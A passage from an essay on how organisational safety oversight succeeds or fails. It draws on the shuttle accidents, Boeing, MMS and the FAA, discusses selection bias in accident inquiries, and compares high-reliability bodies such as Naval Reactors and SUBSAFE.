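The most common failure, found in four of the five cases, was that information didn't reach the people who could act on it. This supports the hypothesis that a responsible body needs to know about problems before a decision. In both shuttle accidents and at Boeing, someone in the organisation knew of the danger, so a better way of passing that knowledge to decision-makers might have saved lives.

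Authority seems to matter less than the theory suggested. MMS and the FAA both had the legal power to stop what was happening, but neither used it in time. A safety team that can veto launches could fail in the same way if its members expected a veto to harm their careers, or if politicians or customers wanted the product badly enough.

Inquiries can't show how often any of these conditions leads to failure, because they only examine cases that ended in disaster. Suppose 1,000 organisations have a safety office, and 800 of those offices get their money from the departments they check. If 1 per cent of each group fails, there will be ten disasters, and eight will involve an office funded this way. Even careful inquiries into all ten would make this funding look dangerous, although it made no difference to the failure rate.

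NASA's own record raises the same difficulty. Between Challenger and Columbia, it flew 87 shuttle missions without losing a crew, and its safety organisation was much the same as the one the board later criticised. Those flights may have been lucky, or the safety staff may have caught problems that investigators had no reason to look for.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to deal with this by studying three organisations with good safety records. Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy set up the second, SUBSAFE, after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, to make sure its submarines could survive flooding. The third, the Aerospace Corporation, is a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. In all three, the people who set the technical requirements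 were independent of the managers responsible for costs and schedules.

The board chose these organisations because they had succeeded, so its examples can't show how many similar ones failed. The comparisons are also rough. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation had checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial rockets. But shuttles had been lost on only 2 of 113 flights, or 1.8 per cent, under a safety system that the board considered broken. A crewed shuttle and an uncrewed rocket differ in many ways, so these figures are weak evidence about their safety offices.

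SUBSAFE provides the best comparison, because the Navy's record before and after it is known. A Navy admiral told Congress in 2003 that the service had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and only one since then, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines also improved in other ways over those decades, so SUBSAFE isn't the only cause of the drop in losses, but the drop is large.

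Naval Reactors is evidence against blaming MMS's failure on its combined missions alone. It designs, builds and tests reactors and also sets the rules for operating them, yet it has one of the best safety records of any organisation that handles dangerous technology. Its leadership was relatively secure, with directors who served for at least eight years, and it expected staff to voice minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, its managers had to look for objections themselves.
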